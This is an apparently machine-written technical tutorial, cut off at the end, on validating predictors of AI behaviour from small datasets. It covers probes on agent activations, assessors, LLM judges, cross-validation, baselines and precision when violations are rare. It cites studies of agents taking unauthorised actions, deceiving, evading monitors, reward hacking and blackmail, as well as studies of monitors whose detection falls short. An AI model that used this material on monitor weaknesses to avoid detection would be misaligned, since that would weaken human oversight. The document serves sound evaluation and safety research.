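# Validating learned predictors of AI behaviour from small evaluation datasets

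## What the predictors predict and what validation must show

A learned predictor of AI behaviour is a statistical model that evaluators fit to past test results to predict how an AI system will behave in situations they have not tested. It may predict whether an agent is about to delete files without permission, or how often next month's release will deceive its users. Validating a predictor means finding out how far to trust its predictions. Statisticians have long had methods for this, but they are harder to apply to AI systems because the data are often only a few dozen labelled runs or a handful of AI models, and because no physical law fixes the form of the relationship between test results and later behaviour.

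*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which sets out this kind of prediction as a research field, illustrates the aim with six imaginary self-driving systems that have the same average performance, 62.5%. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is, so a model with that single input predicts them well. Another's failures depend on fog. Two systems need both inputs to predict their failures, and for the last two neither input explains much. For a passenger about to set off into the mountains, a prediction for that road and weather is much more useful than the average. The paper therefore treats predicting whether the result will be good as a separate problem from the one the AI system solves, with its own inputs and model.

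### Terms

The *target system* is the AI system whose behaviour someone wants to predict, such as a coding agent that a company plans to release. A *predictor* is a model, fitted to evaluation results, that outputs a behaviour, a probability or a rate for the target system. It can be as simple as a straight line through three points.

A *case* is one labelled observation, and what counts as one depends on what the predictor outputs. If it outputs whether an agent will act without authorisation, each agent run is a case. If it outputs an AI model's failure rate, that model's measured rate is a single case, even if it was measured over thousands of runs.

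A *group* is a set of cases that share a source, such as an AI model, a dataset, a domain or a period, so a predictor tends to get them wrong together. For example, ten runs of one agent form a group because a quirk of that agent that causes a wrong prediction in one run will probably cause wrong predictions in the other nine.

*Held-out error* is a predictor's error on cases that weren't used to fit or choose it. If evaluators fit a predictor to 50 runs and it gets four of ten other runs wrong, its held-out error is 40%, even if it fits the 50 runs perfectly. If they try 20 versions and keep the one that does best on the ten runs, they need new runs to measure its held-out error, because the ten were used to choose it.

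### Kinds of predictor

Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, introduced the *assessor*, a model that estimates whether an AI system will succeed or fail on a given input, and proposed that every deployed system should come with one. Given a profile π of the system and a description μ of a situation, the assessor R̂(r | π, μ) outputs a probability for each possible result r. Evaluators train it on the system's test results. It is external to the system and can make a prediction before the system has produced any output. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes an early trial by Zhou and colleagues, whose assessor predicted the success of four GPT-3 variants on a data-formatting task from some features of the task and the size and architecture of each variant. Rejecting every input to which the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of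 success avoided 46% of the failures and discarded 1.5% of the correct answers.

A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes as input the target system's internal activations, the vectors of numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. Alain and Bengio used probes in 2016 to diagnose what information a network's internal states contain. Researchers have since used them as safety monitors, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) fitted probes to forecast unauthorised actions by four open-weight agents. They took the activation vector φ after the agent had finished reasoning but before it wrote its tool call, and computed a score w·φ + b, where a high score forecasts an unauthorised action. The weights w come from the difference between the average activations before unauthorised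 actions and before other actions, corrected for how the activations vary together.

What such a score predicts depends on which cases the evaluators contrasted when they fitted it. Fayyazi and colleagues built each task in two versions that differ in one fact, such as a line of policy, which decides whether the critical action is allowed. Their non-violating cases therefore include the same action taken with permission, so recognising the type of action would not help a probe separate them from violations. Without such a contrast, a probe can score well without predicting what the model will do. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) cites a result by Fomin and colleagues in which a direction in activation space separated two constructed sets of inputs perfectly, yet fired on none of the 342 test rows after which the model acted unsafely. The paper's own probes had the same fault when trained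 on labels for the agent's situation, but retraining them on labels for what the agent went on to do recovered a usable signal, 0.85 on 240 cases.

Other predictors deal only in rates. A *regression* of this kind takes a target system's failure rate on one evaluation or in one domain and outputs its rate somewhere else. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used one as a comparison for a different method. OpenAI had a set of deliberately difficult prompts, and for each category of misbehaviour the team related the unsafe rate x on those prompts to the rate q in real use:

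log q = α log x + β

They estimated α and β from three earlier models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2) and applied the line to GPT-5.4. Fitting two parameters to three points leaves very little data for checking whether the relationship is linear. In the extremism category, all three models had an unsafe count of zero on the difficult prompts, so the logarithm was defined only because the team added a small constant to each count. The forecaster in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) is a language model that uses richer inputs. Its prompt describes the target model, that model's baseline rate of misaligned answers, and how the rates of other models shifted after training on the same dataset. It outputs the probability that the training will raise the target's rate.

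A *worst-case forecast* uses the highest risk scores in an evaluation to predict the top score in a much larger set. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a score that reflects the probability that a query draws out a harmful answer. It fits a line to only the ten highest scores and extends it, for example from a test of 1,000 queries to a deployment of 100,000.

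### Why the data are few

Running an agent through a long task in a realistic environment takes time and computing power, and someone must then establish what the agent did. Mock tools and small models greatly reduce these demands, and Fayyazi and colleagues used them to collect more than 200,000 episodes. But all of these came from four agents and 24 task templates, which fall into eight families such as data exports and access grants. Collecting more episodes from the same templates would increase the number of cases but not the number of groups.

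AI models are even scarcer. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations, but their regression had only three models to learn from. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined 29 evaluation tasks into one risk score and compared it with how often each AI model failed in 400 simulated cases. A model failed if it completed a harmful objective and evaded a monitor. There were 5,200 simulated cases in total, but the headline correlation of 0.84 was calculated across models, so it rests on only 13 data points. By Fisher's standard approximation, a correlation of 0.84 from 13 independent points has a 95% interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.95. That interval is too narrow because the models are not fully independent. Five are Qwen models from a single company, and all 13 come from just eight developers. The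 correlation is also not yet a predictor. To predict a new model's failure rate, someone would have to fit a curve to the 13 points and measure its error on models not used in the fit.

The failures people most want to predict are also rare. In Fayyazi and colleagues' tests, after reading the fact that made an action forbidden, the worst agent took the action anyway in 13% of episodes and the best in 2%. At those rates, collecting 30 violations would take about 230 episodes with the worst agent and 1,500 with the best. Failures can be much rarer in ordinary chat use. Williams and colleagues measured disallowed self-harm content from GPT-5.4 at 3.7 per 100,000 responses, so collecting 30 examples would take about 800,000 responses.

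When real failures are scarce, evaluators sometimes add invented ones. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes probes for deceptive behaviour in agents. There were too few real examples of concealment and equivocation, so a language model wrote additional deceptive and honest dialogues from 12 scenario templates. These dialogues are reasonable for fitting a probe, but they are weak evidence that it works on real agents, because they all come from one model and the same 12 templates.

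### Three claims, one probe

In an invented example that resembles the work of Fayyazi and colleagues but has far less data, a team wants a probe that predicts, from an agent's activations just before a tool call, whether the agent will take an unauthorised action. The team has 60 labelled runs, ten from each of six AI models, and 30 of the runs contain an unauthorised action. (The six models must share an internal layout, since one probe cannot take vectors of different shapes.) The team chose the runs to have enough of both kinds, and unauthorised actions would be much less common in real use.

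The team fits its probe and reports that it works. One possible meaning, the *new-case claim*, is that the probe works on further runs of these six models doing the same sort of task. The evidence for this claim is the probe's error on individual held-out runs. With only 60 runs, the team will probably use cross-validation, which means fitting the probe on part of the data, testing it on the rest, and rotating until it has been tested on every run.

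The team could instead mean that the probe will work on a seventh model, which is the *new-group claim*. Good results on individual runs do not establish this. Suppose three of the models took the unauthorised action in nine runs out of ten and the other three in one run out of ten, which still gives 30 runs with the action and 30 without. A probe that had only learned to tell the first three models from the others would classify 54 of the 60 runs correctly and do about as well on new runs of the same six models, but it would contain no information about a seventh. To test the new-group claim, the team has to leave out all ten runs of one model, fit the probe on the other 50, and test it on the model left out.

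Fayyazi and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on fresh scenarios, but 0.81 on families of safety problem it had never seen. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen violation a higher score than a randomly chosen non-violation (0.5 is guessing), so the probe misordered about one pair in 17 on the fresh scenarios and nearly one in five on the unseen families. An AUROC of 0.81 is still useful, but anyone who had planned around 0.94 would get about three times as many misordered pairs as expected. Neither test involved a new agent, the group that matters most for a new release. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that probe performance similarly depends on the type of deception. A single universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, whereas picking the best probe for each type improved it by 0.108. The larger gain is an upper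 limit, because they picked the probes after seeing the results.

When the target system already exists, testing it on a few inputs is an easier way to extend predictions to a new group. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) predicts a new language model's success on unseen inputs from its results on a small number of tested ones. Because the prediction uses some of the new model's own results, the model is no longer wholly new, and the claim moves partway back towards the new-case claim.

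Third, the team could mean that the probe works under conditions outside the range they tested, which is the *out-of-range claim*. For example, the 60 runs might all have had fewer than 20 tool calls while the product will allow 500, or the product might add a payment tool that no tested agent had. Leaving out models does not test this claim, because the model left out was also tested on short runs without payments. The fitted weights also depend on the mix of tasks tested, as *Beyond the high score* (2025) points out for the coefficients of logistic regression. No law determines how the relation continues outside the tested range, so support for the claim has to come from measurements closer to the new conditions, or from an argument about why the relation should hold there, together with an allowance for being wrong.

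The better studies acknowledge this limit. Williams and colleagues warn that good forecasts across successive GPT-5 models are not evidence that forecasts will stay accurate after a step change in what a model can do, such as gaining new tools. Jones and colleagues extrapolate to far more queries than they tested, but they assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Their results therefore support going from 1,000 queries to 100,000 of the same sort, but don't show that the forecasts would hold if people asked different kinds of questions.

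The team therefore has 60 pieces of evidence for the new-case claim, six for the new-group claim and none for the out-of-range claim. A new release often involves both of the harder claims, because it is a new group and also comes with longer tasks or new tools.

### Who needs which claim

An engineer who wants to monitor the same six agents on the work they already do needs only the new-case claim. The same claim is enough for a company that uses an assessor to reject inputs its current system will probably get wrong, as long as the inputs stay much the same. If customers start to send different material, the assessor may fail unnoticed, so the company has to keep checking a sample. A researcher who argues only that activations carry information about a coming action also needs only the new-case claim, provided the probe is not simply recognising the model or the task.

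An evaluator who hopes to reuse a probe on the next model without labelling another 60 runs needs the new-group claim to hold. So does an outside institute that would like to screen many models with a score that takes little compute, such as the one by Huang and colleagues, and run the compute-heavy simulations only on those that score badly. A business that buys an agent usually needs it too, perhaps without knowing it, because its own documents and procedures are a group the developer never tested.

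People who decide on a release, and regulators who review the decision, mostly need the out-of-range claim, because they are asking about millions of users, longer tasks, and failures that may never have occurred in testing. They also need the new-group claim, since a probe that fails on a seventh model under familiar conditions gives no reason for confidence in that model under unfamiliar ones. If the team with 60 runs reports a cross-validated accuracy of 90%, the decision-makers and regulators should ask how accurate the probe was on each model when trained only on the other five, and how long the longest run was.

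## Choosing a score, a noise ceiling and baselines

Whether a cross-validated accuracy of 90% is good depends on how often the behaviour occurs. Half of the team's 60 runs contain an unauthorised action, so a predictor that always outputs "no violation" would be right half the time, and 90% is a clear improvement. If one run in 1,000 contains a violation in real use, a predictor that always outputs "no violation" would be 99.9% accurate but would miss every violation. Accuracy weights all errors equally, so missing rare violations barely lowers it.

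### What the scores measure

AUROC does not have this problem because it compares pairs of one violation and one non-violation, so its value does not change just because violations become rarer. But it depends only on how the predictor ranks the runs. Halving every probability would make accurate probabilities wrong and leave the AUROC unchanged. AUROC is a reasonable score for a predictor that picks out the 50 most suspicious runs for a person to read, but a poor one if someone will act on the probabilities.

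AUROC also averages over all possible alarm thresholds, but a working monitor uses only one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes a monitor that combines an agent's activations with observable information and has an AUROC of 0.957. With the threshold set to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught 64% of the cases it should have flagged, below the 80% the researchers had required in advance. A team that plans to raise alarms should therefore report the detection rate at a false-alarm rate it can tolerate.

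Predictors that output rates need other scores. Pearson correlation measures how closely the predicted rates rise and fall with the measured ones, but ignores whether they are too high or too low overall. Predictions of 1%, 2% and 3% correlate perfectly with true rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, even though their mean absolute error, the average distance between prediction and measurement, is 18 percentage points. When all the rates are small, mean absolute error can hide large relative differences. If ten AI models deceive users in between 0.01% and 0.2% of conversations, predicting zero for every model gives a tiny error but misses that one model deceives users 20 times as often as another. Evaluators can also report the signed bias, the average of prediction minus measurement, because a predictor that consistently understates a harmful rate is more dangerous than one that overstates it.

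For probabilities of single events, the mean absolute error rewards the wrong thing. If an agent has a 10% chance of breaking a rule, a forecast of 0% has an expected absolute error of 0.10 and the correct forecast of 10% has one of 0.18. The Brier score, which squares the differences, and the log score do not have this fault, since the correct probability gives the best expected result under both. With a as the predicted probability and v as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, the log score over n cases is

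−(1/n) Σ [v log a + (1 − v) log(1 − a)]

and lower is better. The two scores treat rare events very differently. When a violation occurs that the predictor had put at one in 1,000, the log score charges 6.9 for it, and 13.8 if the predictor had put it at one in a million. The Brier score charges almost exactly 1 both times. The log score is therefore more useful where the difference between those two forecasts matters, but it is fragile with few cases. In a set of 60 runs, 59 correct predictions made with 90% confidence cost 6.2 in total, less than a single violation forecast at one in 1,000. A forecast of exactly zero for something that then happens costs infinitely much, so a team should set a lowest allowed probability before it looks at the test results.

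The Brier score is also hard to compare between behaviours. A constant forecast of the average rate q has no skill, but its score is q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when half the runs are bad and about 0.001 when one in 1,000 is. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) uses a rescaled version by Winkler, in which that constant forecast always scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1.

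### When violations are rare

*Precision* is the share of alarms that are true. It depends on the *prevalence* π, the share of runs that contain a violation, as well as on the detection rate D and the false-alarm rate F:

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Suppose the team's probe detects 90% of violations and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless runs. In the balanced set of 60 runs, about 95% of its alarms are true. If 100 of 100,000 runs from the product are violations, then at the same rates the probe catches 90 of them but also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless runs. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms are true, or about 2%.

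*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measures this effect on detectors that read an agent's tool calls to detect whether an attacker has taken it over. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. On the test set, where about half the sessions were attacks, its detection and false-alarm rates imply that about 80% of its alerts were correct. That figure falls to 7.6% when 2% of sessions are attacks, and to 0.4% when 0.1% are. The paper also audits eleven earlier evaluations. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of their test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that percentage.

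Precision also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary sessions and 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks, so its precision at a 2% attack rate could be anything from 3.9% to 11.7%. A team that reports a precision has to give both the prevalence it assumed and the kind of harmless runs it tested. The formula also assumes that violations in real use get the same spread of scores as those in the test.

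Small test sets can also mislead because a predictor may raise no false alarms, which makes its estimated precision 100% at any prevalence. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety filter, instead calculates precision from the lower confidence limit of the detection rate and the upper limit of the false-alarm rate. If the team's probe caught 27 of 30 violations and flagged none of the 30 harmless runs, those limits are 74% and 11% by Wilson's formula, which *SITO* uses. At one violation in 1,000, the cautious estimate of precision is under 1%, so 30 harmless runs are far too few to show that a monitor will be usable when violations are rare.

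### Scoring a predictor together with its system

When an assessor decides which inputs a language model should handle, a model that always fails would rank first if only the assessor were scored, because its failures are perfectly predictable. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore score each assessor and language model as a pair.

The pair rejects every question to which the assessor gives a probability of success below a threshold. Raising the threshold traces an *accuracy–rejection curve*, which plots the language model's accuracy on the accepted questions against the share of questions rejected. To get a single number, the evaluator fixes an error tolerance, finds the lowest rejection rate that meets it, and reports the share of questions still accepted. A system that answers 50% of questions correctly can score higher on this measure than one that answers 66% correctly, if its assessor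 is good enough at predicting which answers will be correct.

Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 492 pairs, each combining one of 41 language models with one of 12 simple assessors that classify the text of the question. On held-out questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, the most accurate language model (a version of GPT-4o) was right about 76% of the time. With a tolerance of 20% errors, the best pair could accept 85% of the questions. The highest share any pair could accept was 22% at a 10% tolerance and 5% at a 5% tolerance. The best pair at each tolerance was different, and the best at 20% could accept no questions at 5%. A team therefore has to fix its tolerance before it compares predictors. On questions from a different benchmark, the best share at 20% fell to about half and no pair could accept any questions at 5%, though that benchmark had no results for GPT-4o.

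The language models date from 2024 and the assessors are basic, so these figures mainly illustrate the score. They concern correct answers, but the same curve would work for safety if "correct" were replaced with "took no forbidden action". The curve's main advantage is that it accounts for how much the assessor rejects, since an assessor that rejects nearly everything can make any system look safe.

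### Errors in the labels

All of these scores assume that the labels are right. In practice a second language model, the *judge*, often reads each transcript and decides whether the behaviour occurred. Its *sensitivity* q₁ is the share of real violations it flags, and its *specificity* q₀ is the share of harmless runs it passes. If the true rate is θ, the judge will on average report a rate of

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

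If a judge has 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and 1% of runs are real violations, it labels about 2.9% of runs as violations, made up of 0.95 percentage points of real violations and 1.98 of harmless runs. About two-thirds of the runs it labels as violations are therefore harmless. A predictor fitted to those labels would mostly reproduce the judge's mistakes, and testing it on more labels from the same judge would not reveal this.

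Solving the equation for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to language-model judges:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With the figures above, 0.0093 divided by 0.93 gives back 1%. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. As J approaches zero, the formula magnifies small errors in the other quantities. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the variance of the corrected estimate scales as 1/J², so a fall in J from 0.9 to 0.3 makes the variance roughly nine times larger.

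The correction can also fail with an excellent judge when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the team estimated the 98% specificity from 100 harmless runs. The 95% interval for the specificity is then about 93% to 99.4%. The corrected rate is 2.5% at the upper end of that interval and negative at the lower end. To correct a rate near 1%, the team must know the judge's false-positive rate to within a fraction of a percentage point, which takes thousands of harmless runs with reliable labels.

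The interval for the corrected rate should therefore include the uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity and specificity. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows one way to do this, for a judge with a sensitivity of 61 out of 70 and a specificity of 91 out of 94. The researchers repeated the correction 10,000 times. Each time, they resampled their data and drew a new sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions with those values. They used the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

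If a judge reports no violations and raises no false alarms, the formula divides zero by the sensitivity and returns zero, however many violations the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in a customer-facing agent and reported a rate of 0% on one batch. In such cases, only independent human labels can put a limit on the true rate.

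Reusing a judge's error rates on a new AI model is also risky, which matters for anyone making the new-group claim. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions, on which Gemma was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate. One judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Estimating the judge's errors separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval became too wide to be useful.

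An alternative called PPI++ did better. It averages the human labels for the model in question, then adjusts that average using the judge's output, which gets less weight the worse the judge is. It put Gemma ahead, though by about 15 points rather than 5. A team that moves to a new model should therefore hand-label some of that model's runs before relying on the old judge.

### The noise ceiling

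Even with perfect labels, a measured rate is uncertain because it comes from a limited number of runs, so a perfect predictor that gave the true rate would still differ from the measurement. The noise ceiling is the score such a predictor would get. Without it, a low correlation could mean either that the predictor is poor or that the measurements are too noisy for any predictor to match.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, estimate the ceiling with a *parametric bootstrap*, which simulates new measurements from a fitted probability model. They start with a measured rate and sample count for each condition, such as a school subject or type of scenario. For each condition, they simulate two new measurements, as if flipping a coin that lands heads at the measured rate, with one flip per original sample. They correlate the two simulated sets across conditions, repeat this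 300 times and average the results. This average is the *reliability*, and its square root is the ceiling. They take the square root because the reliability compares two noisy measurements, whereas a perfect predictor has no noise.

For example, suppose an agent's true violation rates average 30% across conditions, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 20 runs per condition, the noise has the same variance as the true differences, so the reliability is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.71. A predictor with a correlation of 0.6 would then be close to the best possible. With 100 runs per condition, the ceiling rises to 0.91, and a correlation of 0.6 would leave much more room for improvement.

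The bootstrap tends to overestimate the ceiling when there are few runs. It uses the measured rates as if they were the true ones, but noise makes the measured rates more spread out. In the example with 20 runs, it would give a ceiling of about 0.82 rather than 0.71. It also accounts only for sampling noise. If a judge makes the same mistake on every run of a certain kind, the measurements will be repeatable and the ceiling high, even though the labels are wrong.

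Blandfort and Pawar drop any combination of AI model and evaluation with a reliability below 0.5. They also drop combinations where the model behaved identically in every condition, because these have no variation to predict. For example, several of the most capable models had no violations in some tests of agents. Both rules use only the measured behaviour, so they cannot favour one prediction method over another.

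### Baselines

A baseline shows how much of a score someone could get without the predictor. The simplest baseline is a constant, such as the average rate over all past cases. For a new release, it may be the previous release's rate, which Williams and colleagues used as a comparison in OpenAI's study. For the team with 60 runs, it should include each AI model's own violation rate, which alone classified 54 runs correctly in the earlier example.

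A probe that reads activations should also be compared with a predictor that doesn't use them. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* made this comparison on 762 new requests. The predictor using only observable information had an AUROC of 0.907, and adding activations raised it to 0.943. With thresholds meant to allow 5% false alarms, detection rose from 62% to 71%. The monitor could therefore achieve most of its performance without activations.

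Sometimes the target system's own behaviour is the right baseline. A language model that refuses harmful requests already detects them, with its own detection and false-alarm rates. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) sets each monitor's threshold so that it flags as many harmless prompts as the model refused, and finds that the monitors then catch no more harmful prompts than the model did.

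A deliberately crude rule is also worth trying as a baseline. Abbasi and colleagues trained a text classifier that reached an AUROC of 0.996 on a benchmark of hijacked agents. A fixed rule that looked for five phrases used in the benchmark's attacks reached 0.998. The classifier's score was therefore no evidence that it could recognise a hijacked agent when an attacker used different words.

### Strangers to Themselves

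Blandfort and Pawar give the fullest example of how baselines change the meaning of a result. In a study published in September 2026, they tested whether a language model's account of what it would do predicts what it does. The nine evaluations covered demographic bias, knowledge, giving in to a user's pushback, reward hacking (picking a wrong answer because it earns more points), misuse of tools under pressure, lying under pressure, two measures of how a customer-service agent handles forbidden requests, and extreme scenarios such as blackmail. The pool had twelve model entries: six small or mid-sized models, and three frontier models each run with and without reasoning.

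Each evaluation has several conditions. In the pushback test, for example, a condition is a school subject, and its rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user insists on another. Fifteen methods predicted these rates. For eight evaluations, Blandfort and Pawar chose each method's settings on one part of the conditions and wrote down the results they expected. They then scored the remaining conditions, the frozen test split, once. The ninth evaluation, on the extreme scenarios, served only as a test. After exclusions for noise, the averages cover 93 combinations of model and evaluation. The results for six of the methods were:

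| What the prediction comes from | Correlation | Mean absolute error | Signed bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description | +0.04 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| The model's answer about itself, from the exact test items | +0.24 | 0.23 | −0.09 |
| The same items, asked about "capable AI agents in general" | +0.28 | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, from the same items | +0.35 | 0.22 | −0.08 |
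| The model's behaviour in newly generated scenarios | +0.14 | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Average measured behaviour of the other models | +0.53 | 0.18 | −0.01 |

The choice of score affects which prediction method ranks higher. Running the model in generated scenarios has a lower correlation than asking it about the exact items, but also a smaller mean absolute error. Asking about the exact items would therefore suit someone who wants to know which conditions are riskiest, and running the scenarios would suit someone who needs the rate itself.

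The exact items gave a correlation of +0.24, but two comparisons by Blandfort and Pawar suggest that little of this reflects self-knowledge. First, they kept the items the same but asked about AI agents in general, which should have made the answers worse if the model were drawing on knowledge of itself. The general question scored 0.03 higher, a difference within the noise. They also scored each model's answers against the behaviour of every other model. The answers correlated +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with that of the others, so they were hardly specific to the model that gave them.

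When models were shown their own measured rates on other conditions, their predictions reached +0.19. A separate model given the same records reached +0.28, which suggests that the useful information was in the records rather than in self-knowledge that the records prompted. The noise ceilings show that there was more to predict, since the answers from the exact items reached only about a quarter of the possible correlation in the median case. Random variation in the replies does not explain the result, because repeating the questions gave consistent answers.

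One clear effect of asking about the model itself was that, on the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description gave rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than those they gave for AI agents in general. A developer who asks a model whether it would misbehave is therefore likely to get an answer that is both uninformative and too favourable. Frontier models were not detectably better than smaller ones at describing themselves, but the interval for the difference (−0.12 to +0.17) does not rule out a real advantage.

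The average behaviour of the other models predicted a model's behaviour far better than any of the answers did. Blandfort and Pawar use this average to estimate how much there is for a model to know about itself in particular, not as a standard that self-prediction must beat. If the average has correlation r with a model's behaviour and the noise ceiling is c, then 1 − (r/c)² estimates the share of measurable variation that is specific to that model. On knowledge questions the share is about 0.04, because models find the same subjects hard. Even perfect self-knowledge could barely beat the average on these questions, so predicting worse than the average is only weak evidence that a model lacks self-knowledge. On the customer-service agent's forbidden actions, the share is close to 1 and the average correlates −0.09 with a model's behaviour, so even a nearly useless self-report could beat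 it.

A fairer test of self-knowledge is whether an answer adds information beyond the average. Answers based on a description added nothing detectable (partial correlation +0.04). Answers based on the exact items added a little (+0.12), but that gain could come from reading the items well rather than from self-knowledge.

An evaluator who only wants a good forecast has little reason to use a complicated predictor that cannot beat the average of other models' results. The evaluator can compute that average without asking the new model any questions, provided someone has measured the other models under the same conditions.

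Blandfort and Pawar also used the study's frozen test split to check 13 results they had specified in advance. Nine held, one held in part and three failed. For instance, showing the exact items to the model that wrote the new scenarios had raised the correlation by 0.22 during development, but the gain vanished on the test split. The intervals probably still understate the uncertainty, because they treat the 93 combinations as independent although many share a model or an evaluation.

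The average of other models was a much weaker predictor in extreme scenarios such as blackmail, where its correlation with behaviour was only +0.30. Running the model in newly generated scenarios, which predicted poorly elsewhere, reached a correlation of +0.56 on the seven models whose behaviour varied at all. A team therefore needs to compute baselines separately for the behaviour it cares about, because a baseline's strength on everyday errors may not carry over to rare and serious ones.

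## Cross-validation with a few dozen cases

A team has to compute any score on runs that it did not use to fit the predictor. The simplest way is to set some runs aside. But if the team with 60 runs keeps 12 for testing and the probe classifies about 80% of them correctly, the 95% margin of error is roughly 23 percentage points either way, and the probe is fitted on only 48 runs. Cross-validation tests the procedure on all 60 runs while still fitting each probe on most of them. The margin then shrinks to about 10 points if the errors are independent, but runs of the same AI model usually are not independent.

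### K-fold and leave-one-out

In *k-fold cross-validation*, the team shuffles the runs and divides them into K equal parts, called folds. It sets the first fold aside, fits the probe on the other folds, and records the probe's error on each run in the first fold. Then it sets the second fold aside, fits a new probe from scratch, and continues until every run has one recorded error. With K = 10, this produces ten probes, each fitted on 54 runs and tested on six. If eᵢ is the error on run i, made by the probe that did not see that run, the estimate for n runs is

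ē = (1/n) Σ eᵢ

For accuracy, eᵢ is 1 if the probe is wrong and 0 if it is right, so 12 mistakes in 60 runs give an estimated error of 20%. *Leave-one-out cross-validation* is the case K = n, where the team fits 60 probes, each on 59 runs, and tests each on the run left out.

With a larger K, each probe trains on nearly as many runs as the final one, which the team will fit on all 60. This matters more when there are many inputs. In *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate*, Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues (2023) simulated regressions with different amounts of training data. Increasing the training set from 40 cases to 80 reduced the mean absolute error from 0.94 to 0.86 with ten inputs, and from 1.44 to 1.01 with 1,000. A probe that has thousands of activations as inputs is closer to the 1,000-input case, so two-fold cross-validation, which trains on only 30 runs, could make it look much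 worse than it is. Going from 54 training runs (ten-fold) to 59 (leave-one-out) usually matters much less.

Leave-one-out also gives the same result every time, because it involves no random division. But when the two classes are balanced, it can score a weak predictor below chance. If the team leaves out a violation, the other 59 runs contain 29 violations and 30 harmless runs. A baseline that always predicts the more common class will therefore predict "harmless", and it will predict "violation" for every harmless run left out. It gets all 60 wrong, although its accuracy on new balanced data would be 50%. A probe that has learned very little can show a milder version of this effect. *Stratified* folds avoid the problem because they all have the same mix of classes, such as three violations and three harmless runs in each of ten folds.

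AUROC needs larger folds because it compares pairs of one violation and one harmless run. Leave-one-out folds contain no pairs, so the team would have to pool scores from 60 probes, whose scales may differ. *Validating the Validation* (Robinson, Glen and Lee, 2019) reanalyses drug-discovery data, including a dataset with three test folds of 30 to 35 compounds that had only three, one and six members of the rarer class. In the first fold, the 95% interval for one classifier's AUROC ran from 0.02 to 0.94. In the second, the usual method could not produce an interval. For 60 balanced runs, ten stratified folds are a sensible default for accuracy or the Brier score, but five are better for AUROC because each fold then contains 36 pairs instead of nine.

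K-fold results also depend on how the runs are divided. The team can repeat the procedure with, say, 20 random divisions and average the results. This reduces the variation due to the division, but the result still depends on which 60 runs the team collected. Gorriz, Martin Clemente and colleagues (2024), in *Is K-fold Cross Validation the Best Model Selection Method for Machine Learning?*, simulated laboratories that each drew 20 cases from the same population. The true accuracy was around 90%, but half of the laboratories could expect values above 95% and the other half values around 85%. A laboratory could not discover that its sample was unusually easy by dividing the same cases again.

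### Which error cross-validation estimates

The team wants to know the error of the probe it will use, but Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, show that cross-validation is better understood as estimating the average error of models that the same procedure would produce from other samples of the same size.

Their proof covers ordinary least-squares regression when the linear model is correct and the noise is normally distributed with constant variance. For a given set of inputs, the fitted coefficients are then statistically independent of the residuals (the differences between the observed and fitted outcomes). The fitted model's true error depends only on its coefficients, and the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, so the estimate gives no information about whether this particular fit is better or worse than usual. If a second team measured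 fresh outcomes for the same inputs, its cross-validation estimate would be as good a guide to the first team's model as the first team's own.

Cai and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 90 cases and ten inputs. The cross-validation estimates averaged 0.859 and the true errors averaged 0.851, but across datasets the two were almost independent. The standard deviation was 0.025 for the true error of the fitted model and 0.073 for the estimate. In this example, the noise in the estimate is therefore a bigger problem than the question of which error it refers to.

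The independence is weaker for models that use *regularisation*, a penalty on large weights that limits how closely a model can fit noise. When Cai and colleagues simulated a regularised regression with 1,000 inputs, the correlation between the estimate and the true error was 0.40. Most probes are regularised, so the theorem does not apply to them exactly. Even so, the team should describe its 80% as the accuracy of its fitting procedure with about 60 runs. It needs fresh runs to learn whether its own probe is better or worse than that.

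### Why the usual interval is too narrow

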